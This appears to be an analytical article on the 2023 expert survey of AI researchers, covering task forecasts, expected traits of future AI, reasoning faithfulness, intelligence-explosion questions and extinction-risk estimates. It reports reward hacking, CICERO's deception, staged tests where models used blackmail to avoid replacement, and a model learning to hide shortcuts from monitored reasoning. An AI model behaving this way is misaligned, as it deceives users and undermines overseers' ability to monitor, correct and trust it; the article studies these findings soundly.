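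Solving a long-standing math problem had the longest forecast of the 39 tasks, at 27 years. Grace and colleagues describe a system that receives a list of problems that mathematicians have long failed to solve, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". In November 2026, three years into the forecast, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

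The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread among the whole numbers. It belongs on the list because it is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof is also correct. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and that Lean's own community has verified it. The clause about human input is the only condition left to check.

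Alpöge says he mattered most at the start. He had been combining two ideas, one of them already new, in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a part of the real problem that resembled that setting. He says Claude then began to pull ahead and "far outpaced" him near the end.

His main example concerns the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's solution to a related problem about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method uses a function that equals zero many times over at the points to be counted. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero "many times over". Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, so the chain grows without limit as *X* does. Alpöge expects this proposal to astonish other mathematicians.

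An expert chose the line of attack for this proof, which is the kind of input the survey ruled out, so the proof does not meet the description as written. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) goes further in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, arguing that current AI could not have done it alone. He points to months of close collaboration with an exceptionally talented mathematician. But this shows only that Alpöge helped, not that Claude would have failed without him. To find out, someone would have to give the model the problem and nothing else, perhaps many times.

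The Riemann proof breaks the rule on human input, but the task is probably feasible, since the survey asked what a lab could achieve within a year of deciding to. A lab whose model outpaced an expert through the later stages of that proof in 2026 has a good chance of solving some open problem without an expert in 2027.

The description is also more lenient than it looks, because a system has to solve only one problem, which can be the easiest on the list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that before the Riemann proof, one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI was solving just happened to be easy for it. That would matter to anyone comparing AI with mathematicians in general, but it doesn't affect whether this forecast has come true.

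Like the survey's respondents, other forecasters expected a longer wait. Yudkowsky also noted that just a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters had predicted one in 2035. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

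Respondents expected AI to produce publishable theorems five years before it solved the unsolved problem, but the theorem task now looks further from settled. AI systems had solved a number of well-known open problems by late 2026, and journals would publish many of those proofs. However, the task description asks for a system that does this "routinely and autonomously" and also comes up with the theorems. So far, people have mostly supplied the questions, because solving a famous problem makes a better demonstration than proving a new theorem. Those proofs don't test whether a system can decide what is worth proving, which is a large part of a mathematician's work.

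### Writing, music and games

The best-seller and Top 40 song tasks require work "good enough" to reach the list. Actually reaching it would be strong evidence of that quality, but sales also depend on other factors, such as whether a novel has a publisher or a famous author. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart, so this is far short of reaching the main Top 40, but it showed that people would pay for an AI-generated song.

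AI could partly imitate a particular artist before the survey. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI copies of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and millions of people heard it before streaming services took it down. A person had written the song, and AI only changed the voice. Since then, programs such as Suno and Udio have begun producing whole songs from a short text prompt. The survey's example was a song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. A company that ran such a test would risk a lawsuit, so the lack of a well-known success is only weak evidence that AI can't do it.

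The game tasks are also hard to score, in their case because labs lost interest in them. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari test set. Respondents in 2023 still predicted that AI would manage the Atari task around 2028 to 2030. They may not have known about Agent57, or they may have taken "all Atari games" to include the hundreds outside the test set. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, in 2019, but it got its information through a special interface, while the survey required a system to play from video of the screen. The survey's Go task limits the machine to as many practice games as a top player has had, about 50,000 in the survey's example. Labs have little to gain from attempting this now that their programs already beat everyone without the limit.

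One task that still looks hard is to pick up a randomly chosen computer game and play it about as well as a human novice within ten minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red*, a game that many children finish, for the first time in May 2026. It needed about 112,000 steps, even though its training data presumably included a lot about the game. Respondents expected the ten-minute task to be feasible around 2028 to 2030, which looks reasonable.

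### Robots

The survey's standard for folding laundry was the speed and quality of the median clothing-store employee. Folding has been a popular robot demonstration for years, and in 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them. Weave Robotics has since offered a folding machine for homes. The company estimates that it takes 30 to 90 minutes per load, much longer than the employee would need, and a remote operator sometimes has to correct it.

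Robots have also built small structures from LEGO bricks, but the survey's task was to build any LEGO set from its instructions, with hardware not designed for the purpose. Large sets have thousands of pieces, some of them tiny or flexible, and an early mistake can spoil everything built on top of it. Wiring a house requires similar handwork, plus drilling, crawling through tight spaces and following safety rules in a building the robot has never seen, so respondents were right to put it well after the other two.

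Progress in running was much faster. In April 2025 the winning robot in Beijing's first half marathon for humanoids took about two hours and 40 minutes. A year later a robot made by the phone company Honor covered the distance in about 50 minutes, compared with a human world record of about 57 minutes. At that pace it would run 5 km in around 12 minutes, ahead of the human road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. It did not race the fastest human runners over 5 km, so a strict judge could say the task has not been achieved, but it could surely hold its half-marathon pace over the shorter distance.

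### How to score a forecast that isn't due

A 50% date is the year by which a task is given an even chance of being feasible, not a prediction that it will happen in that year. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, about half of the tasks would become feasible before their dates and half after. A single early or late arrival therefore can't prove a forecast wrong, and a task dated 2030 that is still undone in 2026 doesn't count as a miss.

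A simple list of surprises in 2026 would make the respondents look too cautious even if they had been well calibrated. Most of the 39 dates are still in the future, and the list can include tasks that AI has already achieved early but not tasks that it will achieve late, which can't be identified until their dates have passed.

A fairer method compares the number of tasks achieved with the number the forecasts implied by the same date. The HLMI curve can serve as a rough guide to the probabilities for earlier years. It reached 10% in a sixth of the time it took to reach 50%, and 20% in a third. If the task curves had the same shape, a task given a 50% chance by 2028 had about a one-in-three chance of being feasible by December 2026. The chance was about one in five for a task given a 50% chance by 2032, and about 7% for the unsolved problem.

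These probabilities add up to between three and four expected successes among the fifteen tasks in the table. Five tasks are clearly met, which is only slightly more. If half of the seven disputed tasks also count, the total is eight or nine, which would mean the respondents were much too cautious. The fifteen tasks are not a random selection, and their outcomes are related, since better language models helped with nearly all the programming and mathematics tasks.

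Nobody has an official role in settling those disputes. When AI Impacts, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, published an assessment of the older task forecasts in early 2023, its author described the judgements as somewhat subjective. The assessment used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

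Brier score = (1/*N*) × [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*_N − *o*_N)²]

A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents did only slightly better, at 0.21. But they had the overall pace about right, since their forecasts implied that nine tasks would be completed by then, and ten were, according to the assessment. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times as long would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening every wait by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29.

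The 2023 dates need extra care because some of the tasks were arguably already feasible at the time of the survey. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the 2016 forecasts with events up to 2023, lists simple Python programming as achieved in 2021 and three kinds of question answering as achieved in 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 met some of the 2022 survey's milestones within months. When a task was already feasible, respondents who gave a later date either didn't know about the result or read the task description more strictly, so their answers don't show how well they can predict progress.

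Judgments differ widely on when AI can learn to sort lists of numbers much longer than any in its training data. Asterisk counts this as achieved in 2022, but a year later the survey's respondents gave it a 50% chance of happening only by about 2028 to 2030. A language model can easily write a program that sorts a list of any length. However, the task description requires the system to learn to sort without being given the form of the solution, and a model that has read thousands of sorting programs has arguably been given it.

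The forecast dates vary little between groups of researchers, with a few exceptions. For 30 of the 32 older tasks, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts by NeurIPS and ICML authors differed from those of the other authors by less than seven months. The two groups' forecasts for beating professional testers at all Atari games were four and a half years apart. An error of a year or two on one task may therefore mean very little, but differences in who answered can't explain the gap between 2026 and 2050 for the unsolved problem.

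### Which way the errors run

The largest errors so far are in research and mathematics, the work respondents knew best, where they expected AI to need decades. The wrong forecasts about programming also tended to be too cautious, and experts later made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 panel whose median forecast for 2026 on a hard coding benchmark was 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than doubled that figure soon after the panel's survey closed.

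One likely reason is that a computer can quickly check answers to these tasks. It can run a program, test a patch or verify a proof, so a lab can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. A robot learns from physical attempts, which are slow and break things, or from simulations that never quite match real cloth and cables. That would also explain why running came early. Engineers can simulate legs on a road fairly well, and a running robot doesn't have to handle objects.

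The 2016 forecasts offer a better test of this difference because more of their dates have passed. According to Asterisk, respondents then expected AI to write simple Python code by 2026 and fold laundry by about 2021. AI managed the programming five years early but still hasn't managed the laundry, at least five years after the forecast date. Respondents also expected AI to assemble any LEGO set and win the 5 km race by 2026, but it has so far only won the race. In 2023 respondents gave dates several years later for laundry and LEGO, so the errors for those tasks may be smaller this time.

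## What did respondents expect advanced AI to be like?

Most respondents expected some of the leading AI systems of 2043 to talk like experts and to reach their goals in unexpected ways. They were much less confident that people could trust any of those systems to explain its own actions. The median respondent thought technological progress was unlikely to become ten times faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but likely to do so within 30.

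### Eleven traits in 2043

In a question new to the 2023 survey, respondents considered eleven traits and rated the chance that at least some of the leading AI systems of 2043 would show each one. Between 649 and 667 people rated each trait. Grace and colleagues chose traits that often come up in arguments about AI risk. The traits concern how capable, predictable and self-directed the systems are, whether they do what people want, whether people can trust them, and how easily users can talk them into breaking their own rules. The table gives six of the eleven.

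| Trait of at least some leading systems in 2043 | Respondents' answers |
|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% said likely or very likely |
| Talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% said likely or very likely |
| Frequently behave in ways that surprise humans | 69.1% said likely or very likely |
| Sometimes deceive humans to achieve a goal, without humans intending it | Median of even chance or higher |
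| Explain their actions accurately enough to be trusted | Median of even chance |
| Take actions to attain power | Median below even chance |

Respondents were divided on every trait, and at most 55% chose "very likely", the top answer, for any of them. This was true even of talking like an expert, which GPT-4 could already do on many subjects.

Taking actions to attain power was the only one of the eleven traits with a median rating below even chance. Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister, because it is central to an argument that AI could cause human extinction, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out at length in 2022. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them. Respondents who rated the trait unlikely may have rejected this reasoning, or accepted it and expected developers to prevent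 the behavior. Some may also have taken "power" to mean control over people or governments, rather than something milder, such as an AI giving itself access to more computers.

### How low a bar is "at least some"?

One leading system with a trait is enough to make "at least some" nearly true, so the phrase sets a low bar. Suppose five companies each have a leading system in 2043, and each system has the same probability *p* of having a trait, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has it is

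1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

If each of five leading systems independently had a 13% chance of having a trait, the chance that at least one had it would be about 50%. Real systems would not be independent, because companies copy each other's methods and train on similar data. If all five were certain to be alike, the chance that at least one had the trait would equal the chance for each. A respondent who thought there was a 50% chance that at least one leading system would have a trait might therefore have put the chance for any particular system anywhere from about 13% to 50%.

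Because the question asked only whether at least some systems would have each trait, the answers about unwelcome traits sound more alarming than they are. Someone can think it likely that some system in 2043 will deceive people and still expect most systems to be honest. The same wording makes the answers about welcome traits sound more reassuring than they are. If there is an even chance that people can trust at least some systems to explain their actions, there is also an even chance that they can't trust any system to do so.

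For the same reason, the answers about power are more optimistic than they look. The median respondent thought it more likely than not that no leading AI system would take actions to gain power.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, his commentary on the preprint, Mowshowitz called these results "not even close to a consistent set of probability distributions". He pointed out that some traits imply others. For example, a system that deceives people when nobody intended it to has found an unexpected way to achieve a goal, so the second trait must be at least as likely as the first. But traits that seem to contradict each other can both be likely under this wording, because one company's system might explain itself honestly in 2043 while another's deceives its users.

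He also asked how unintended deception could possibly not happen by 2043. But the survey question was about the systems of that year, not whether any system would have shown the trait by then. A respondent who knew of deceptive systems in 2023 could answer "unlikely" without contradiction if they expected developers to solve the problem by 2043.

### Which of these traits has AI already shown?

AI systems had found unexpected ways to achieve goals years before the survey. In 2016 OpenAI described a program trained on a boat-racing game that learned to score more points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets than it could by finishing the race. Its designers had rewarded points because they assumed that a program that scored well would also win.

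Six weeks before the survey opened, *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) argued that a range of existing AI systems had learned to deceive people. The paper defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth", so a system can deceive people whether or not it has anything like a conscious intention. One well-known case is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta had tried to make CICERO honest, but it sometimes promised other players support and then attacked them.

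Whether an AI can talk like an expert is harder to assess because there is no agreed test for it. Exams are the closest measure. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored people with doctorates on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Answering exam questions is only part of what an expert does in conversation, but the trait only required an AI to talk like an expert, and only "on most topics". The best systems very likely met that standard by 2026, 17 years before the question's date of 2043.

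The 2025 evidence on whether AI systems take actions to attain power comes mainly from staged tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where each model had a goal and faced replacement or a conflict with its employer. Models from every developer sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail, to protect their position or their goal. Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave few harmless options and said it knew of no such case in real use. The models were trying to keep a position rather than gain a new one, so a strict reader might not count this as attaining power.

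Google's safety report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) is somewhat more reassuring. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google designed to elicit sabotage. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading, much like the boat that circled the lagoon.

These findings support some of the 2043 forecasts much more strongly than others. Companies have little reason to give up an ability once they have it, so since some systems talk like experts in 2026, some will almost certainly do so in 2043. But developers are trying to eliminate deception and attempts to gain power. A respondent who rated these behaviors unlikely was partly predicting that safety research would succeed, and examples from 2023 or 2025 can't show whether it will.

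### Would users know an AI's reasons by 2028?

Respondents answered a separate question about whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know "the true reasons" for a system's choice. The survey defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way that humans can understand, even if the decision was wrong. For example, an AI that turned down a good loan applicant because of their postcode would meet the definition if it gave the postcode as its reason.

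Most of the 912 respondents were pessimistic:

| Chance that users will know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds (40–60%) | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

These shares add up to 101% because of rounding. AI Impacts' results page gives 5% for "very unlikely", which must be a misprint, since the page's five figures add up to 80%. The error understates the size of the second-largest group of respondents and makes the field look far less sceptical than it was.

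The median answer was "unlikely" for 2028, compared with "even chance" for trustworthy explanations in 2043. This difference does not show whether researchers expected progress in between, because the 2028 question was about typical systems, while the 2043 question was about whether at least some systems would give such explanations. With five independent systems, as in the earlier example, an even chance that at least one would do so means a chance of about 13% for each, which is within the "unlikely" range. The two medians are therefore compatible with no expected progress, but also with a good deal of it if respondents thought that all leading systems would be much alike.

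### What do models' written explanations show?

Since late 2024, many leading models have written out their reasoning in plain language before giving an answer. Most respondents in 2023 had not seen models trained to do this at length. The written steps may not be what produced the answer, so a user who reads them may still not know how the model reached its conclusion, which is what the 2028 question described.

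*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning is a true account of how they reach their answers. The researchers added hints to exam questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. A true account should have mentioned the hint each time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

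*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by another Anthropic team, examined the internal processes a model used for simple arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer with one process, worked out the last digit with another, and combined the results. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method schools teach, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The answer was right and the explanation was easy to understand, but the model had not done the sum that way. This is a clear failure by the survey's definition, even though nobody had given the model a reason to hide anything.

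Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so it had partly learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar effect in March 2025.

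Written reasoning is still useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several companies and institutes, argued that it gives developers a valuable but fragile way to catch misbehavior. A model may need to write down intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, so its plans are more likely to appear in the text. A monitor that catches many bad plans is useful even if it misses some. But that isn't enough for users who want to know the true reason for a particular choice, because they can't tell whether the explanation they're reading is accurate.

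The sceptical majority therefore looks right so far, with just over a year to go before 2028. Typical systems would have to improve a lot to explain themselves correctly by then, and users would also need a way to check the explanations.

### Would AI set off an explosion of progress?

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable one. The survey included three questions about this idea, and each participant who reached this part got one of them.

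In the first question, respondents rated how likely an argument was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

In the other two questions, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the chances of two developments within two years of it and within 30 years. The first was a dramatic speedup in global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. The second was the existence of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The table shows the median answers in all three surveys.

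| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feedback argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Only one of the five medians changed in seven years, while the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about when such machines would arrive, but not about what would happen next. The medians may also have been stable partly because people with no firm opinion are likely to answer with round numbers such as 10%, 20% or 50%. A median of such answers can stay the same even when opinions shift.

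The median for the feedback argument also hides a lean towards doubt. Of the 299 people who rated it, 9% thought it quite likely to be correct, 20% likely, 24% about even, 24% unlikely and 23% quite unlikely. The sceptics outnumbered the believers by 47% to 29%. If about ten of the people in the middle had chosen "unlikely", the median would have been "unlikely" as well. (The journal's chart of these answers attaches the percentage ranges to the wrong labels, so that "quite likely" appears as 0–20%. The page by AI Impacts has them the right way round.)

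### Do these answers fit together?

The answers to the first two questions are more consistent than they seem, partly because they cover different periods. Respondents gave a median of 41–60% to an argument about a tenfold speed-up in under five years, but a 20% chance to one within two years of HLMI. If that chance rises to 80% after 30 years, it would be around 26% to 40% after five, depending on how steeply it rises at first. The feedback loop could also begin before HLMI, since AI might do nearly all research while people were still better at cutting hair or fixing roofs.

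Mowshowitz objects that the low numbers for two years make no sense. He thinks machines that do everything better than people would obviously make technology progress ten times faster, unless people chose not to use them. In the respondents' defense, much technological progress happens outside computers. A clinical trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, and a chip factory takes years to build. Better machines would shorten these delays but might not remove most of them in two years.

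He is just as dismissive of the 10% chance that AI would be vastly better at all professions two years after HLMI. He argues that a machine that does everything better than people is vastly better from the start. This is probably true of most professions but not necessarily of all. When machines overtake people at the last task, they may at first be only slightly better or cheaper at it.

His objection is stronger because the survey counted machines as vastly better if they were vastly cheaper, and the cost of running AI has been falling very fast. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of language model performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the task. Even the slowest of those rates would make a system about 80 times cheaper in two years. If costs kept falling like that after HLMI, 10% would be far too low for desk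 jobs. But a robot plumber also needs motors, hands and maintenance, whose prices fall much more slowly.

The answers about later decades seem odd given the definition of HLMI, but they agree quite well with the late date for full automation of labor (FAOL). The forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Multiplying the two gives at least a 30% chance of such AI by 2077, and it would be able to do every job. The dates that Adamczewski calculated imply roughly a one-third chance of FAOL by 2077. This comparison mixes medians with averages and uses answers from different people, so the close match may be luck. Still, it suggests that respondents pictured HLMI as a powerful technology that would need decades more to master the hardest jobs, rather than as the point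 at which machines had overtaken people everywhere.

There was modest evidence for the feedback loop in 2025. In May, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found a way to cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. That is far less than a factor of ten, and the argument assumes that AI does nearly all research and development, not just some of it. How strong the loop could become depends largely on which inputs limit progress, which respondents also had views on.

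### What did respondents think had driven progress?

Respondents estimated how much less AI would have advanced over the previous decade if one of five inputs had been halved: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on making training datasets larger and more available, funding, or progress in algorithms (the methods by which AI systems learn and run). They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least, but that all five inputs had contributed substantially.

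Computing may have come first partly because the survey asked respondents to imagine its cost falling about half as far "on a log scale", which measures change by multiplication. If the price of computing had really fallen by a factor of 20, half as far on that scale would be a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. A dollar would then have bought less than a quarter as much computing, which is a larger cut than the halving of researchers' effort that respondents compared it with.

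The inputs also overlap, because funding pays for both researchers and computers, and researchers produce the algorithms. The answers therefore can't be read as shares of the credit and need not add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues found far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% for funding, for example, would mean that AI would have made no progress in a decade with half the funding, which is hard to believe.

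Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms a much larger role in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the level above which President Biden's October 2023 executive order had required companies to report a model to the government. According to Kaplan, public estimates of how much computing went into Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders may have credited computing for gains that came from better methods.

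Kaplan and the respondents could both be right, because they were describing different periods. The respondents looked back over roughly 2013 to 2023, when companies went from training models on a few graphics chips to training them on thousands. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023, supports the respondents. It found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, but growth in computing still accounted for most of the improvement. Much of that growth, however, came from larger budgets rather than cheaper chips.

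Better algorithms also depend on computing. Researchers often can't tell which of two training methods is better without trying both, and a small trial doesn't always predict the results of a large one. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If computing had been more expensive, researchers would have run fewer experiments and algorithms would have improved more slowly.

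Automated researchers would mainly add to researcher effort and algorithmic progress, the two inputs that respondents rated lowest. If respondents were right, the feedback loop would be weaker than the argument for an intelligence explosion requires. The loop would be stronger than their ratings imply if algorithms now drive most of the progress, as Kaplan reports. But automated researchers would still need chips for experiments, so a thousand times as many researchers would not make progress a thousand times faster unless the supply of computing power grew too.

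## How likely did they think human extinction or disempowerment was?

The median respondent put the chance at 5% in three of the survey's four questions on the subject and at 10% in the other. The means were higher, between 9% and 19%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

### The four questions

Almost everyone who took the survey answered two of the questions in the table. One was about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity, and the worst of its five outcomes was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was one of three direct questions at the end of the survey. All three were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (an extinction-level outcome, for short), but they differed in the cause or the time limit.

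| Question | What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | An "extremely bad" impact, assuming HLMI exists at some point | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | "Future AI advances" causing an extinction-level outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing one | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
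| 100-year | "Future AI advances" causing one "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last column in two ways. In their discussion of the direct questions, they write that 41% to 51% of respondents gave a chance "greater than" 10%, but in the abstract and the chart they write "at least" 10% or "10% or higher". The difference could be large, because many people choose round numbers like 10%. For the control question, only "at least" can be right, because if 51% of people had answered more than 10%, the median would have been more than 10%.

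Answers to the general question and the control question were closer than their medians of 5% and 10% suggest. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. If four more in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, that median would also have been 10%.

All four means are well above the medians because a few very high answers pull them up. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. With a median of 5%, answers could be at most 5 points below the median but up to 95 points above it. The top 5% of respondents, who gave at least 70%, account for at least 3.5 points of the 16.2% mean.

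### Optimists who still saw a risk

Respondents to the overall-impact question gave its two good outcomes a combined average probability of 52% and its two bad outcomes 27%. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That 48% made up about a third of all respondents and more than half of the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance.

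Among respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely than good ones, 59% still gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Only about one in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 25% or more.

Other surveys have also found more optimists than pessimists among experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors in which 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters forecast a positive effect, compared with 42% of the public. Neither question covers the long run for all of humanity, so the percentages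 aren't directly comparable with the 68%.

### Did researchers become less worried after 2022?

Respondents' mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the questions that asked directly about human extinction or disempowerment changed very little, according to figures in the preprint by Grace and colleagues.

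| Question | Mean in 2022 | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | 14% (559 answers) | 9% (2,704 answers) |
| General | 15.7% (149 answers) | 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| Control | 20.5% (162 answers) | 19.4% (661 answers) |

The 2022 means for the direct questions are uncertain by about four points either way, so they could hide a small fall. But answers to the overall-impact question fell by more than a third, and a fall that large on either direct question would have been visible even with so few answers.

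The mean chance of an extremely good outcome also fell slightly, so respondents may have moved towards the moderate outcomes without becoming more hopeful overall. Alternatively, less worried people may have left the 2022 survey early, since only 76% of its respondents answered the overall-impact question, compared with 97% in 2023. But that should have raised the 2022 answers to the direct questions too. The survey doesn't offer a good explanation of why one measure fell and the others did not.

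The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had medians of 2% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, so the 2% may not mean that researchers were less worried that year.

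### The answers don't fit together

AI could cause human extinction in several ways. Terrorists could use it to design a virus, or governments could give it control of weapons and stumble into a war. Losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them together:

P(any AI cause) = P(loss of control) + P(other AI causes only)

Respondents gave a higher probability to human extinction or disempowerment from loss of control of AI (mean 19.4%, median 10%) than from any AI cause (mean 16.2%, median 5%). These estimates are inconsistent, because loss of control is itself an AI cause.

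Different, randomly chosen people answered the two questions, so the contradiction is between the groups and not within any one person's answers.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The answers to the two questions had standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 23 and 26 points, so the standard error of the gap between the means is

√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) ≈ 1.2 points

The actual gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times as large, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 answers differed in the same direction.

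Naming a cause may make an outcome seem more likely because people can picture how it would happen. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported this effect among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of the same suspension *and* a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario required both events.

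Some respondents may also have misread the control question as "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" That probability could easily be higher than the chance of extinction from AI in general, because it applies only to cases where people have already lost control.

Answers to the 100-year question were more consistent with answers to the general one. An outcome can't be more likely within a century than over all time, and the mean for the 100-year question was lower, at 14.4% compared with 16.2%. Taken literally, these figures imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls in the next 100 years.

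The answers about overall impact are harder to reconcile with the answers about extinction. The survey gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, so an extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as an extinction-level one. Respondents also assumed that HLMI would exist, which should make AI more dangerous. But the mean probability they gave an extremely bad outcome was only 9%. In this case the same people answered both questions, so some of them must have given an extinction-level outcome the higher probability.

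That isn't always a contradiction. A respondent might expect people to hand power permanently to machines that look after them well, and count this as disempowerment without calling it extremely bad. AI could also cause extinction before HLMI arrived. But the format of the questions probably also made a difference. Anyone who gave 50% to an extremely bad outcome had only 50% left for the other four outcomes. The direct questions had no such constraint, so people who were unsure could write 50%.

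Grace and colleagues say the answers to the three direct questions were mostly consistent with each other and close to the answers about an extremely bad outcome. They suggest that respondents who assigned probability to an extremely bad outcome were mainly thinking of extinction or disempowerment. The medians are compatible with this, but the mean answer to one of the direct questions was 16.2%, which is not very close to the mean of 9% for an extremely bad outcome.

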